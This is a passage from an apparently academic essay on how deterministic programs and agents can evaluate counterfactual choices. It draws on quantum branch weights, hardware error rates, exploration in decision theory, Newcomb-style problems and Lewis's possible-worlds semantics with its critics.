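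The objection may be stronger when the chooser is a person. Albrecht and Phillips trace the randomness of a coin toss to nerve signals whose timing varies by about a millisecond. They attribute this variation to the jostling of molecules in water, which they regard as quantum in origin. In their simple model, the variation changes how far the coin turns by about half a rotation, enough to decide between heads and tails. Aaronson, in *Can computers become conscious?*, points out that we know how to copy a program and rerun it with everything else the same, but not how to do this with a brain. So we can run A again and see what it chooses, but we don't know how often Alice would choose coffee if we could restart her from the same state.

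### How much weight the wrong answers have

Although there is no exact number of branches, Wallace argues that the combined weight of all the branches with some large-scale feature is very well defined. For example, the branches where tomorrow is sunny could have a combined weight of 0.7. So we can ask about the combined weight of the branches in which A's machine, given one second to decide, prints something other than "10".

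The best evidence comes from data centres. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report on silent data corruption in Google's machines, in which a program finishes normally, with no warning, but its output is wrong. They estimate that about 1,000 chips in every million cause it, with figures for individual platforms between 318 and 1,857. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a similar finding from Meta, of about one machine in 1,000. When Google tested processors known to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks.

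Dividing by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the rate for a bad chip:

820,000 / (10⁹ × 3,600) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per second.

Only one chip in 1,000 is bad, so for a chip picked at random the figure is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. On this estimate, that is the combined weight of the branches in which A's decision goes wrong, and nearly all the rest contain a machine that prints "10". If A made the same decision every second, it would go wrong about once every 140 years.

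This calculation assumes that branch weights match long-run frequencies, which many-worlds quantum mechanics needs in order to agree with experiment. It also assumes that A uses one chip and runs it under as heavy a load as Google's tests did. Most generously, it assumes that any wrong output during that second changes which bill A names. Most wouldn't, and some of those that did would make A print gibberish instead of "5".

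Other simplifications make the estimate too low. A few very bad chips could pull the average well above the median, and Google regards its count of bad chips as a lower bound. Stray radiation also causes errors in chips that have no defect. Mitra and colleagues say it causes far fewer errors than a defective chip does, but because only one chip in 1,000 is defective, radiation could still add a similar amount to the average as defects do.

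The GIMPS figures give a more pessimistic estimate. If a typical run took ten days, which is a guess because run times vary widely, an error rate of 1.5 per cent per run is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per second.

That is about a hundred times worse. But volunteers run these tests on home computers, many of which lack error-correcting memory, and almost any flipped bit ruins the result. Even at that rate, the branches where A answers correctly have a combined weight of 0.99999998.

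Error-correcting memory can't remove all hardware errors, because many faults arise in the circuits that do the arithmetic. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind used for AI in data centres. About 1 per cent of the corrupted results were obvious failures such as infinity, and the great majority looked like ordinary numbers. Fewer than 40 per cent of the bit-flip events involved a single bit, the case that the usual memory codes can repair.

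The figure of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ is also an average over machines. If A's chip is sound, the true weight is probably much lower, and if the chip is defective, the weight is probably about a thousand times higher. A defective chip could be in a state that guarantees a mistake on this calculation, and then nearly all later branches would contain the same wrong answer. Mitra and colleagues found that a bad chip doesn't fail every time it runs the same task, because its internal state, voltage and temperature vary. Some of that variation is already settled when A starts to deliberate, so it doesn't distinguish one later branch from another.

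A may also fail to answer. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites Meta's training run for its Llama 3 language model, in which 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Memory failures caused 17 per cent of them, or about one per billion seconds of GPU time. If A's hardware behaved similarly, the branches where a memory failure stopped it would have about four times the total weight of those where it silently gave a wrong answer.

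Engineers can reduce the weight of the wrong answers further by running A's code on three separate machines and taking a majority vote. At least two machines must then fail together to produce a wrong answer. If each fails independently with probability p, the chance of this is about 3p², or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. No design brings it to exactly zero, so there is probably *some* branch where A takes the 5, but that doesn't settle what happens afterward in that branch.

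### How far language models fit the description

Much of the variation in a language model's answers comes from random draws, which are usually made by a pseudo-random number generator. This is a deterministic procedure that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed produces the same draws in every branch where the machine works properly, so varying answers do not by themselves make language models a counterexample.

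Even with the random draws turned off, a model's answers can vary, and Thinking Machines Lab traced this variation to batch size. The lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the next token, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight as "New York City". When the engineers kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 answers were the same.

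*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the answers agreed for so long because rounding differences are normally too small to change which token is most likely. They matter only when two candidates are almost tied. After one token changes, the rest of the text can diverge, because the model takes its own earlier words as input. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the GPUs can also change the answers. The effect was especially large in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different final answer.

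Other users can also influence an answer when the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. *DiFR* (2025) explains that these parts have limited capacity, so which ones process a token can depend on the other requests the server is handling.

This variation doesn't require noise inside the chip. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits each time. But the variation probably does make answers differ between branches. Users' nervous systems and network delays affect when requests arrive, so branches that separated a few minutes ago are likely to have different requests waiting at the server. Eight answers in 1,000 is more than 30 million times the estimated rate of hardware errors for A. A language model can therefore word its answer differently across a substantial weight of branches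 while every chip works perfectly. The computation has received different input in those branches, just as A would have if it had read a different time from the clock.

Hardware randomness is the only one of these sources that engineers design to turn microscopic events into different outputs. If Albrecht and Phillips are right about the origin of thermal noise, those events are quantum. Suppose a model gives "10" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, and the server picks between them using fresh bits from an entropy source. Then the branches where it answers "5" have a combined weight of about 0.4, compared with less than a billionth for A. The random bits are still input to the program. Whether an agent could learn what its options lead to by randomising this way is a separate question.

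## Why hardware faults and random choices give the wrong consequences

Suppose a particle strike makes A's machine take the 5. A then has 5 dollars in that branch, which is the correct consequence of taking the 5. But this is partly luck, because the bill's value doesn't depend on whether the machine is working properly. When the outcome also depends on the machine's condition, a faulty branch can be very misleading.

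### The agent that always goes left

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It might go right if a cosmic ray (a fast particle from space) damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. The agent always goes left because it expects going right to end badly.

To put numbers on this, say the left path pays 10 dollars. The right path pays 100 to a sound agent, but a damaged agent that takes it loses 1,000. Only damaged agents go right. If q is the probability of damage, the expected payoff given that the agent goes right is

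(q × −1,000) / q = −1,000.

The q cancels, so the result doesn't depend on how rare the damage is. Whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in ten billion, the agent compares 10 with −1,000, goes left, and misses out on 90 dollars.

In many-worlds terms, q is the combined weight of the branches in which the agent's circuits are damaged. The agent loses 1,000 in all of them. These branches show what happens to damaged agents on the right path, but a sound agent needs to know what would happen if it took that path while sound, and no branch contains that case.

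Experience won't correct the mistake either. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent that can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An agent that almost always takes the $1 expects to lose $900 if it takes the $100. That prediction is accurate, because the agent takes the $100 only when a ray has hit it. It therefore never sees what would happen if it took the $100 without being hit.

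An agent that almost always takes the 100 will stick with it when given the same choice, because for this agent, taking the 1 dollar is a sign of a cosmic ray and means a net loss of 999. Both agents predict their own futures accurately, and they face the same bills, rays and hospital. They disagree about which bill is dangerous only because they have different habits, so these predictions can't help them decide which habit to have.

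Soares and Fallenstein had used a similar case to diagnose the problem. Their agent, supposing that it has taken the best action, infers that cosmic rays have compromised it and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. This happens because conditioning on an action brings in whatever would in fact have caused the agent to take it, even though the action would not bring about those causes.

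*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) argues that conditioning doesn't need replacing. In its example, Emma is predicting a decision by Dan. However carefully she inspects him beforehand, he may change slightly before running the computation, so she should give every possible decision some positive probability. This is a reasonable view of hardware, and it gets rid of the 0/0. But if Dan is a deterministic program and Emma has worked out what it returns, the other decision has a positive probability only because Dan may have changed, so conditioning on that decision gives her a prediction about a changed Dan.

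Conditioning on something very unlikely also magnifies any error in the original estimate, because it requires dividing by a tiny probability, as *Musings on Exploration* points out. If the probability is one in ten billion, an error of a ten-millionth of a dollar in the numerator becomes an error of 1,000 dollars in the answer.

Some hardware faults would flip only the final output bit and leave the rest of the machine sound. In those branches the agent would take the right-hand path and collect its 100 dollars, which is the correct answer. A defender of the physical account could appeal to these branches, but nothing in the quantum state marks them as the relevant ones. We pick them because the fault changes the action and nothing else that matters, which is what we already imagine when we evaluate a causal counterfactual.

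### Exploring on purpose

Epsilon-exploration makes sound agents go right occasionally, where otherwise they never would. The agent normally takes the action it thinks best, but with a small probability ε it takes a different one. Every action then has a positive probability, so the agent never has to divide by zero.

Exploration also provides data. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists as its first obstacle that "untaken actions are not observable". An agent that wrongly believes the right-hand path is terrible will never see evidence to the contrary unless exploration makes it take that path.

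In the example, suppose sound agents explore the right-hand path with probability ε, while damaged agents still always take it. The expected payoff given "right" is now approximately

(100ε − 1,000q) / (ε + q).

This figure exceeds the 10 dollars on the left once ε is more than about 11 times q. Exploration can therefore be rare, as long as it is much more frequent than damage. If q is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, the hardware error rate estimated earlier for A, exploring once in a million decisions would bring the figure to about 99.75 dollars. The agent would then start going right routinely.

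This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could learn that the right-hand path yields 100 when it is exploring, but still expect a bad outcome from that path when it isn't. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

Exploring can also be dangerous. In a comment on the web version of *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant notes that an agent can't reset the real world, and that some actions it tries, such as shutting itself off, can't be undone. An agent with a source of randomness could instead explore extremely rarely, and learn what happens by simulating worlds in which its random numbers came out differently.

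This method is about as close as a practical design gets to learning from other branches. The agent has to simulate them because decoherence prevents it from observing them. Garrabrant objects that the method assumes the environment isn't also learning from those possible worlds. If other agents are, they might punish or reward the agent in one world for what it does in another.

### The honest guard who sometimes steals

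An agent can learn the wrong lesson from exploring, even when exploring is safe and its hardware works. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. The interviewer either judges character very well or can read the applicant's source code.

Suppose the job pays 1,000 dollars and the guard could steal goods worth 300. The interviewer rejects anyone whose chance of stealing is above 1 per cent, but tolerates anything up to that as a one-off anomaly. An agent that steals only when exploring, with probability 0.01, gets the job. It gets 1,000 dollars if it stays honest and 1,300 if it steals, so theft appears to be worth an extra 300. But if the agent therefore adopts a policy of stealing, the interviewer will see this in its code and reject it,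 and it will get nothing.

If the exploration depends on a quantum event, there are real branches, with a combined weight of 0.01, in which a sound guard steals and ends up with 1,300 dollars. These branches correctly show the result of an unexpected theft, but not the result of being a thief.

A causal decision theorist, who judges an act only by what it causes, could defend the 1,300. Once the guard has the job, stealing brings in another 300 and can't change the interviewer's earlier decision. This reasoning is fair for a single act, but whoever writes the guard's code is choosing a policy, and no available policy lets the guard routinely steal and still earn a salary.

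Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give a more realistic example in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day. This experiment would probably favour careful driving, because the fall in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if a whole fleet were known to be careful, other drivers might cut in front of the cars and refuse to give way. Journeys would then take much longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit would disappear. Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers already bullying timid self-driving cars.

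One possible fix is to explore in a way that others can predict, so that the agent sees how the world responds to reliable behaviour. *Predictable Exploration* finds that if the agent can also predict the exploration, it no longer gets good counterfactuals, because it knows which action it is about to take. The exploration therefore has to surprise the agent, but it will then also surprise an interviewer who knows no more than the agent does.

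### Consulting a quantum coin

Suppose a new program, Q, chooses between the two bills by measuring an electron's spin. It takes the 10 if the result is "up" and the 5 if the result is "down". Q sets the probability of "up" to 0.9 by adjusting how the electron is prepared. The same code runs correctly in every branch, but Q ends up with 10 dollars in branches with a combined weight of 0.9 and with 5 dollars in the rest.

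These branches do not contain the alternative choices that the defender of branches in the 2009 exchange wanted, although they seem to. The electron's spin is input, like any other random number, and Q's code allows only one output for each result. Q itself contributed only the decision to consult the coin and the choice of odds, and its code and earlier input had already fixed both. So, leaving hardware faults aside, Q consulted the coin at odds of 0.9 in every one of these branches, and there are none in which it used odds of 0.5 or took the 10 without consulting the coin.

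As Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, explains, we can think of a randomising device as enlarging the set of options. An agent that could choose between two actions can now choose any probability of taking one rather than the other. For Q, if p is the probability of taking the 10, the average payoff is

10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p.

This is highest when p is 1. The general reason, which Icard gives, is that a random choice can't be worth more than its best possible result when its value is just the average of the values of its possible results. So if Q reasons well about its coin, it will stop using it and take the 10 every time. Then only faults produce branches where Q takes the 5, even though Q still needs to know that the 5 is worth less.

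Q could also toss a fair coin to choose between taking the 10 with probability 0.9 and taking it with probability 0.5. But this is just a more elaborate way of taking the 10 with probability 0.7, and Q's code still determines that it will use this procedure rather than another.

None of this would matter much if the result of each action were the same at all odds. In Newcomb's problem it isn't. A predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a smaller prize beside it. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor responds to the agent's odds. If p is now the probability of taking only the closed box, doing so pays 10p on average and taking both prizes pays 5 + 10p. The average over both actions is

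p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

The formula is the same as for Q's two bills, so the best policy is again to set p to 1. But now, whatever odds the agent uses, it gets 5 more on average in the branches where it takes both prizes than in those where it takes one. If it always takes both because of this difference, its average payoff falls to 5, half of what it could have had.

The agent can't tell these two situations apart from branches in which it used the same odds. It also needs to know whether the payoffs would change if the odds did. Bell and colleagues prove that a learning program that scores each action by its results and keeps exploring can settle only on a policy whose actions look best while the program follows it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both prizes.

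A predictor may know the probabilities of a program's choices without knowing which choice it will make. Bell and colleagues think this is the more realistic assumption for AI, because a program can act at least pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can find out the probabilities it uses. Garrabrant makes the same assumption in a game of matching pennies. The agent wins if its coin matches the predictor's, and the predictor picks heads if the agent's probability of heads is below one half, and tails otherwise. Suppose the agent plays heads with probability 0.3. The predictor picks heads, so the agent wins in every branch where it plays heads and loses in all the others. If the agent concludes from this that it should always play heads, the predictor switches to tails and the agent never wins. The agent does best by playing heads with probability 0.5.

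Sometimes the outcome depends on whether the agent uses a coin to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an old puzzle in which Death, a perfect predictor, will be waiting tomorrow in whichever city the agent decides to go to. Any ordinary decision is fatal, but a truly random coin that even Death can't predict gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of survival. In some branches the coin sends the agent to Aleppo and it lives. An agent that simply decided to go there would die, so those branches don't show that going to Aleppo is safe.

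*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares policies directly. It considers a set of hypotheses about its environment, works out the lowest expected reward each policy could get under any of them, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest. It finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. Such an agent has to represent how the predictor would respond to policies the agent isn't following, and tossing a coin at fixed odds doesn't provide that information.

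### When randomised branches give the right answer

There is still a good case for learning from random choices, the same one as for randomised trials in medicine. If patients decide whether to take a drug, those who take it may be younger, and their youth may be why they recover. Age is then a confounder, something that affects the outcome independently of the treatment and is unevenly spread between the groups. Icard explains that researchers can balance the groups for the confounders they know about, but can't list them all. If they assign the treatment at random, the confounders nobody thought of also balance out as the number of patients grows.

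In the cosmic-ray case, damage is a confounder because it affects both which path the agent takes and how much it gets. Alice's taste for tea is another. A quantum coin removes both confounders because its result is independent of the state of the circuits and of what the agent wants. In one respect it is better than a medical trial, which has to compare different patients. Q's branches contain the same machine with the same past, and at first they differ only in how the coin landed.

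Garrabrant accepts this. He says that if we give an agent private random bits and promise that they don't affect the rest of the world, we have in effect given it a causal counterfactual. The agent can compare exploring and taking the 5 with exploring and taking the 10, and the difference between the outcomes is due to the bills.

The promise has to cover side effects as well as predictors and copies. Someone might respond to the randomising itself, as in the Troll Bridge puzzle, where a troll blows up a bridge precisely when the agent is exploring. But the promise often holds, at least roughly. Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly like Newcomb's problem. They expect most of a self-driving car's surroundings, for example, to respond to what the car does rather than to its policy. A wet road's effect on braking doesn't depend on the car's policy, so random tests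 of the brakes would give good estimates of stopping distance.

In these cases the physical account gets the right answers, but it needs an extra assumption. Icard states that an action must be worth the same whether the agent chose it deliberately or a random device selected it. Q can't check this by looking at other branches, because there are none in which it deliberately took the 5. The assumption is a causal one, that whatever leads to the action affects the payoff only through the action itself. We need it before we can treat the coin's branches as evidence about a deliberate choice.

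Program A doesn't toss coins, so it has no randomised branches to learn from. If we justify the claim that taking the 5 would leave A with 5 dollars by saying that this would have happened if A had tossed a coin and taken the 5 as a result, we only replace one counterfactual about a deterministic program with another.

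## Nearby possible worlds with a changed past or broken laws

Quantum branches all obey the laws of nature and develop from a single initial state. David Lewis's possible worlds can have a different past from ours or break our laws, so in many of them A's machine takes the 5 and otherwise works normally. It is hard to say which of these worlds shows what would happen here if A took the 5.

### How Lewis ranks worlds

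Lewis judges a counterfactual by the worlds most similar to ours in which its "if" part holds. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that this gives the wrong result for "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust". Suppose the button worked, but Nixon never pressed it. A world where he presses it and the signal fails seems much more like ours than a world destroyed by war. So Lewis's account seems to imply that pressing the button would have done no harm.

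Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied by working out which kinds of similarity have to count. He assumed that the laws are deterministic, so that two worlds which both obey them perfectly are exactly alike either at all times or at none. He then compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button:

- **One small violation.** History matches ours until just before the press. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, contrary to our laws. The laws hold from then on, and the war follows.
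- **A different past.** Nothing ever breaks our laws, so this world differs from ours at every time, however remote.
- **A stopped signal.** Extra neurons fire, and then another small violation stops the signal. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and a tape has recorded the click.
- **A perfect cover-up.** After the press, countless violations of many kinds remove the signal, the fingerprints, the click, Nixon's memories and the light that left through the window. From then on the world matches ours exactly.

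Lewis calls a violation of our laws a "miracle". We think the war would have followed, so the world with one small miracle has to come out closest. Lewis gets this result with four priorities, the most important first:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied miracles.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches our world *perfectly* as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local miracles.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

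The cover-up fails on the first priority, and the different past fails on the second. Stopping the signal requires an extra miracle and produces only an approximate match.

Lewis thinks we should work out this order from the counterfactuals we already accept. We can use physics to determine whether two worlds match and whether an event breaks a law, but not whether a long stretch of perfect match matters more than avoiding a small miracle. We can still apply a rule fitted to familiar cases to new ones. But our evidence for the rule is our existing grasp of counterfactuals, which is what we were hoping physics would explain.

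A version for computing shows why the order matters. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning Based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a world by its facts and its causal rules, and treats a small miracle as a minimal change to the rules. One world is at least as close as another if it keeps all the rules the other keeps and changes no facts that the other leaves alone. In the paper's example, pressing key 3 makes a video game character jump, but nobody is pressing it. If the player pressed key 3, the character only *might* jump, because keeping the rule means changing an extra fact, and the ranking doesn't compare that change with breaking the rule. The character *would* jump only if we add that the rule stays in force.

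Lewis's order also explains why we usually hold the past fixed. In an example he borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so someone could argue that if he asked, there would have been no quarrel and Jack would help. Lewis calls this a back-tracking argument, and thinks we accept such arguments only in special contexts. "If A took the 5, its programmer would have to have written different code" is also a back-tracking argument.

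### A world where one signal flips

The closest world to ours where A takes the 5 matches ours for as long as possible. A has the same code and input, and works out that it should take the 10. Just before the output, a voltage on one wire jumps from one end of its range to the other, and the machine takes the 5. The laws of physics hold from then on, and A has 5 dollars. So "if A took the 5, it would have 5 dollars" is true, as it should be.

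Lewis's ranking therefore selects a hardware fault, rather than different code or different input. Conditioning on a real fault instead made the agent that always goes left expect to lose 1,000 dollars on the right-hand path, because conditional probability averages over the faults that actually occur, and most of those do further harm. Lewis's ranking selects the fault that disturbs least, however improbable it is. In that case the agent's circuits work properly before and after the flip, so it would have collected its 100 dollars. Unlike the quantum state, the ranking gives us a reason to choose the harmless faults.

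The timing of the miracle can still cause trouble. A later miracle leaves more of the past intact, so A's records will show "10" when the machine takes the 5. If A checks its records and pays an engineer whenever they disagree with its output, the engineer's fee becomes a consequence of taking the 5. We would rather consider a case where A takes the 5 because it decided to, but that needs an earlier miracle, and so a shorter period that matches the actual past. Lewis does allow a brief transition before the act, because otherwise a matchstick a foot from the matchbox would have to reach it instantly, but he leaves the details vague.

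Copies and predictions of A also stay as they were. Suppose an identical machine ran A's code on the same input yesterday, and each machine gets a 20 dollar bonus if the other takes the 5. Since the code returns "10", each gets 10 dollars. A program that returned "5" would have earned 25 dollars on each machine. But in Lewis's nearest world where A takes the 5, yesterday's machine still took the 10, so A gets only 5 dollars. A causal decision theorist accepts this, because nothing A does today can affect yesterday. Yet the comparison requires two machines to give different answers to the same calculation, which happens only when one malfunctions.

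In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), which Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle discuss in *Nihil Obstat*, Lewis argued that being able to act otherwise doesn't require being able to break a law of nature. He was answering Peter van Inwagen's objection about human freedom. Applied to A, the objection is that if a miracle would have occurred had A taken the 5, A could take it only if it had power over the laws. Lewis agreed that if he had raised his hand, something would have broken a law. But the miracle would have come before the hand moved, and raising the hand would neither have been a miracle nor have caused one. Throwing a stone faster than light would be different, because the throw itself would break a law.

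In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends Lewis against van Inwagen, but thinks Lewis's own view of laws can't rule out an ability to perform miracles. On that view, laws are just the regularities that best summarise what happens.

In A's case the reply works well enough, since the signal flips before the output and A's output doesn't cause the flip. However, A's deliberation doesn't cause the flip either. The miracle happens to A's machine after A has finished choosing.

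### The past, the laws and the act

Under determinism, either the past or the laws must vary if A's machine is to do anything else. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, presents the problem as four plausible claims that can't all be true. For A they are:

1. If A had taken the 5, there would have been no miracle.
2. If A had taken the 5, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
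3. If A had taken the 5, something would have been different.
4. If two things would each have been true, so would anything that follows from them together.

Every fact about a deterministic world follows from its initial conditions and its laws. So claims 1, 2 and 4 imply that every actual fact would have stayed the same, which contradicts claim 3.

Lewis rejects claim 1, while Cian Dorr rejects claim 2 and holds that the past would have been different all the way back. A's code could still have been the same, because a slightly different early universe might have sent a stray particle into A's machine at the right moment.

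Dorr's choice has an advantage for anyone who wants physics to supply the alternatives, because his worlds obey our laws, whereas Lewis's nearest worlds are physically impossible. If a physical counterfactual has to rest on a physically possible history, Lewis's account doesn't provide a physical counterfactual for A. But on Dorr's view, the early universe would have been different if A had taken a different bill.

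### Betting on the past and on the laws

This matters in practice for causal decision theory. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow argues that all of the theory's founders relied on counterfactuals. In the simplest version, the value of an act *a* is

U(a) = Σ P(if *a* were done, outcome *o* would result) × V(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and V(o) is how much the agent values each one. Arif Ahmed designed bets for which this formula seems to give terrible advice.

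In Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes in determinism and must either raise or lower her hand. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers it. Her payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

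On Lewis's account, the remote past would be the same whatever Suzie did, so P would have the same truth value either way. Whether P is true or false, she does 9 dollars better by raising her hand, so causal decision theory recommends raising it. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses 1 dollar, whereas if she lowers it, P is true and she wins 1 dollar. Suzie can work this out in advance, so by following the theory she would be choosing a certain loss over a certain gain.

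Ahmed had already argued in *Causal Decision Theory* (2013) that the theory also fails for a bet on the laws. In Gallow's version, the agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that there are never any miracles:

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Bet a is obviously better. But suppose the agent takes it and wins 10 dollars. On Lewis's account, there would have been a miracle if the agent had taken bet b, so bet b would have paid 11. Now suppose the agent takes bet b and wins 1 dollar. There would have been a miracle if the agent had taken bet a, so bet a would have paid nothing. Bet b looks better in both cases, so causal decision theory recommends it, and the agent gets 1 dollar instead of 10. Dorr's account handles this case correctly, but Gallow shows that it fails in the same way if we replace "no miracle" with a true description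 of the initial conditions.

A version for program A needs no fundamental physics. Bet a pays 10 dollars if the machine's output matches what its code returns, and nothing otherwise. Bet b pays 1 dollar if they match and 11 if they don't. If the code returns "a", then in Lewis's nearest world where the machine prints "b", the machine has made an error, so b would have paid 11. If the code returns "b", the nearest world where the machine prints "a" also contains an error, so a would have paid nothing. A program that chose by these counterfactuals would choose b and collect 1 dollar, while a program that chose a would almost certainly collect 10.

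Giving up determinism doesn't remove the problem. Ahmed describes chancy laws under which raising the hand amounts to a bet with a 20 per cent chance of winning 3 dollars and an 80 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar. Lowering it amounts to a bet with an 80 per cent chance of winning 1 dollar and a 20 per cent chance of losing 3 dollars. Raising the hand loses 20 cents on average and lowering it gains 20 cents, but causal decision theory still recommends raising it. Chance also makes Lewis's account harder to apply. *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026) lists the account's reliance on deterministic laws as one of two major hurdles to extending it to quantum theory.

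### Replies to the bets

Schwarz (2021), in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, agrees with Ahmed about the laws but not about the past. He thinks the wording of Suzie's bet makes lowering her hand look better than it is. If the person offering the bet settles it by watching her hand, her payoff depends on her hand and not on the remote past, so causal decision theory also recommends lowering it. He thinks the test should instead involve an agent who simply wants the past to have been a certain way and slightly prefers to raise her hand. Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, with the past acting as a prediction that she will lower her hand. Since she can't affect the prediction, he leans towards raising the hand, though he is also tempted to say there is no fact about what she should do.

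Ahmed had anticipated the comparison with Newcomb's problem. He replies that many thoughtful people would take both prizes in that problem, but that everyone he has asked about Suzie's bet, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", would lower their hand. If Schwarz is right about the wording, though, that agreement is weak evidence about the version that matters.

The bet on the laws is harder to explain away. In *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), Schwarz imagines that you have strong evidence for some laws, L, and for a description of the early universe that together with L entails that you will lower your arm. Lowering your arm signals that you accept both, and raising it signals that you reject at least one. You should obviously lower it. But L or the description is false in every possible world where you raise your arm, so raising it seems guaranteed to send a true signal. The same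 problem arises with conditional probability, so it isn't specific to Lewis's ranking.

Schwarz suggests that we could perhaps evaluate an act by listing the states the world might be in and assigning the act a result in each, instead of looking at possible worlds where the agent does it. In the state where L and the description are both true, we would assign "a false signal" to raising the arm, even though no possible world combines that state with a raised arm. Schwarz has doubts about this. If we say that L and the description would still be true if the agent raised the arm, we have described a contradiction, and it is unclear how to value one.

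Gallow keeps both the past and the laws fixed by rejecting claim 4. His counterfactuals come from a causal model, in which we change the act and hold fixed whatever it doesn't influence. The act doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, so bet b would still have paid only 1 dollar, and causal decision theory recommends bet a. The same reasoning applies to the bet on the initial conditions. Gallow admits that writing down a model proves little, since anyone could write one in which cutting his toenails decided the 2016 US election, so he also offers a theory of when a causal model is correct.

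Schwarz explains this solution in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023) but isn't convinced by it. One of his doubts from 2014 seems to apply here too. If we can't combine the things that would have been true, it is hard to say what whole outcome we are valuing. That may be tolerable for A, which cares only about money. But A's 5 dollars would then be the result of changing one variable in a model rather than something that happens in a possible history.

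In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) also go beyond possible worlds in one of their two proposals. They blame the standard theory of counterfactuals, on which deterministic laws would have been false if anyone had acted differently, and suggest adding impossible worlds to it. Their other proposal changes how we describe the bets.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no ranking of possible worlds can satisfy a causal decision theorist completely. Let D say that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and suppose the agent thinks D is probably true. Elga considers two choices:

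- **Betting on the laws.** Raising a hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. The agent wants only to speak the truth, and so should raise it.
- **Newcomb on the past.** Let H say that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises the hand. H being true is worth, say, 1,000,000 to the agent, and keeping the hand down is worth 1,000. The agent can't affect 1900, so a causal decision theorist keeps the hand down.

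Take any theory that values an act by averaging the values of the worlds where it happens, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that it happens. Let *x* be the probability of D on the supposition that the hand goes up. H is true in every such world where D holds, so H has a probability of at least *x* on that supposition. To keep the hand down however valuable H is, the agent must give H at least as high a probability on the supposition that the hand stays down. But if H is true and the hand stays down, D must be false, so denying D would be correct with a probability of at least *x*. Endorsing D would be correct with a probability of *x*, so the agent has no reason to endorse it.

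The proof holds regardless of where the probabilities come from, which could reflect similarity, ordinary conditional probability or the weights of quantum branches. A causal decision theorist must either give up one of the two verdicts or stop valuing acts by the possible worlds where they happen.

Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, tries another solution, which treats laws as predictors. Fusco denies that an agent evaluating two choices must suppose each from the same starting probabilities, since these can depend on what the agent is about to do. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, notes that once an agent learns that it has done an act, "if I did this, that would happen" is true just when that does happen. Fusco argues, from assumptions that causal decision theorists and their critics share, that an agent's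 probabilities for counterfactuals about its own acts collapse into ordinary conditional probabilities. If this is right, causal decision theorists can't rely on such counterfactuals to keep their theory distinct from evidential decision theory.

### Whether the past would have stayed the same

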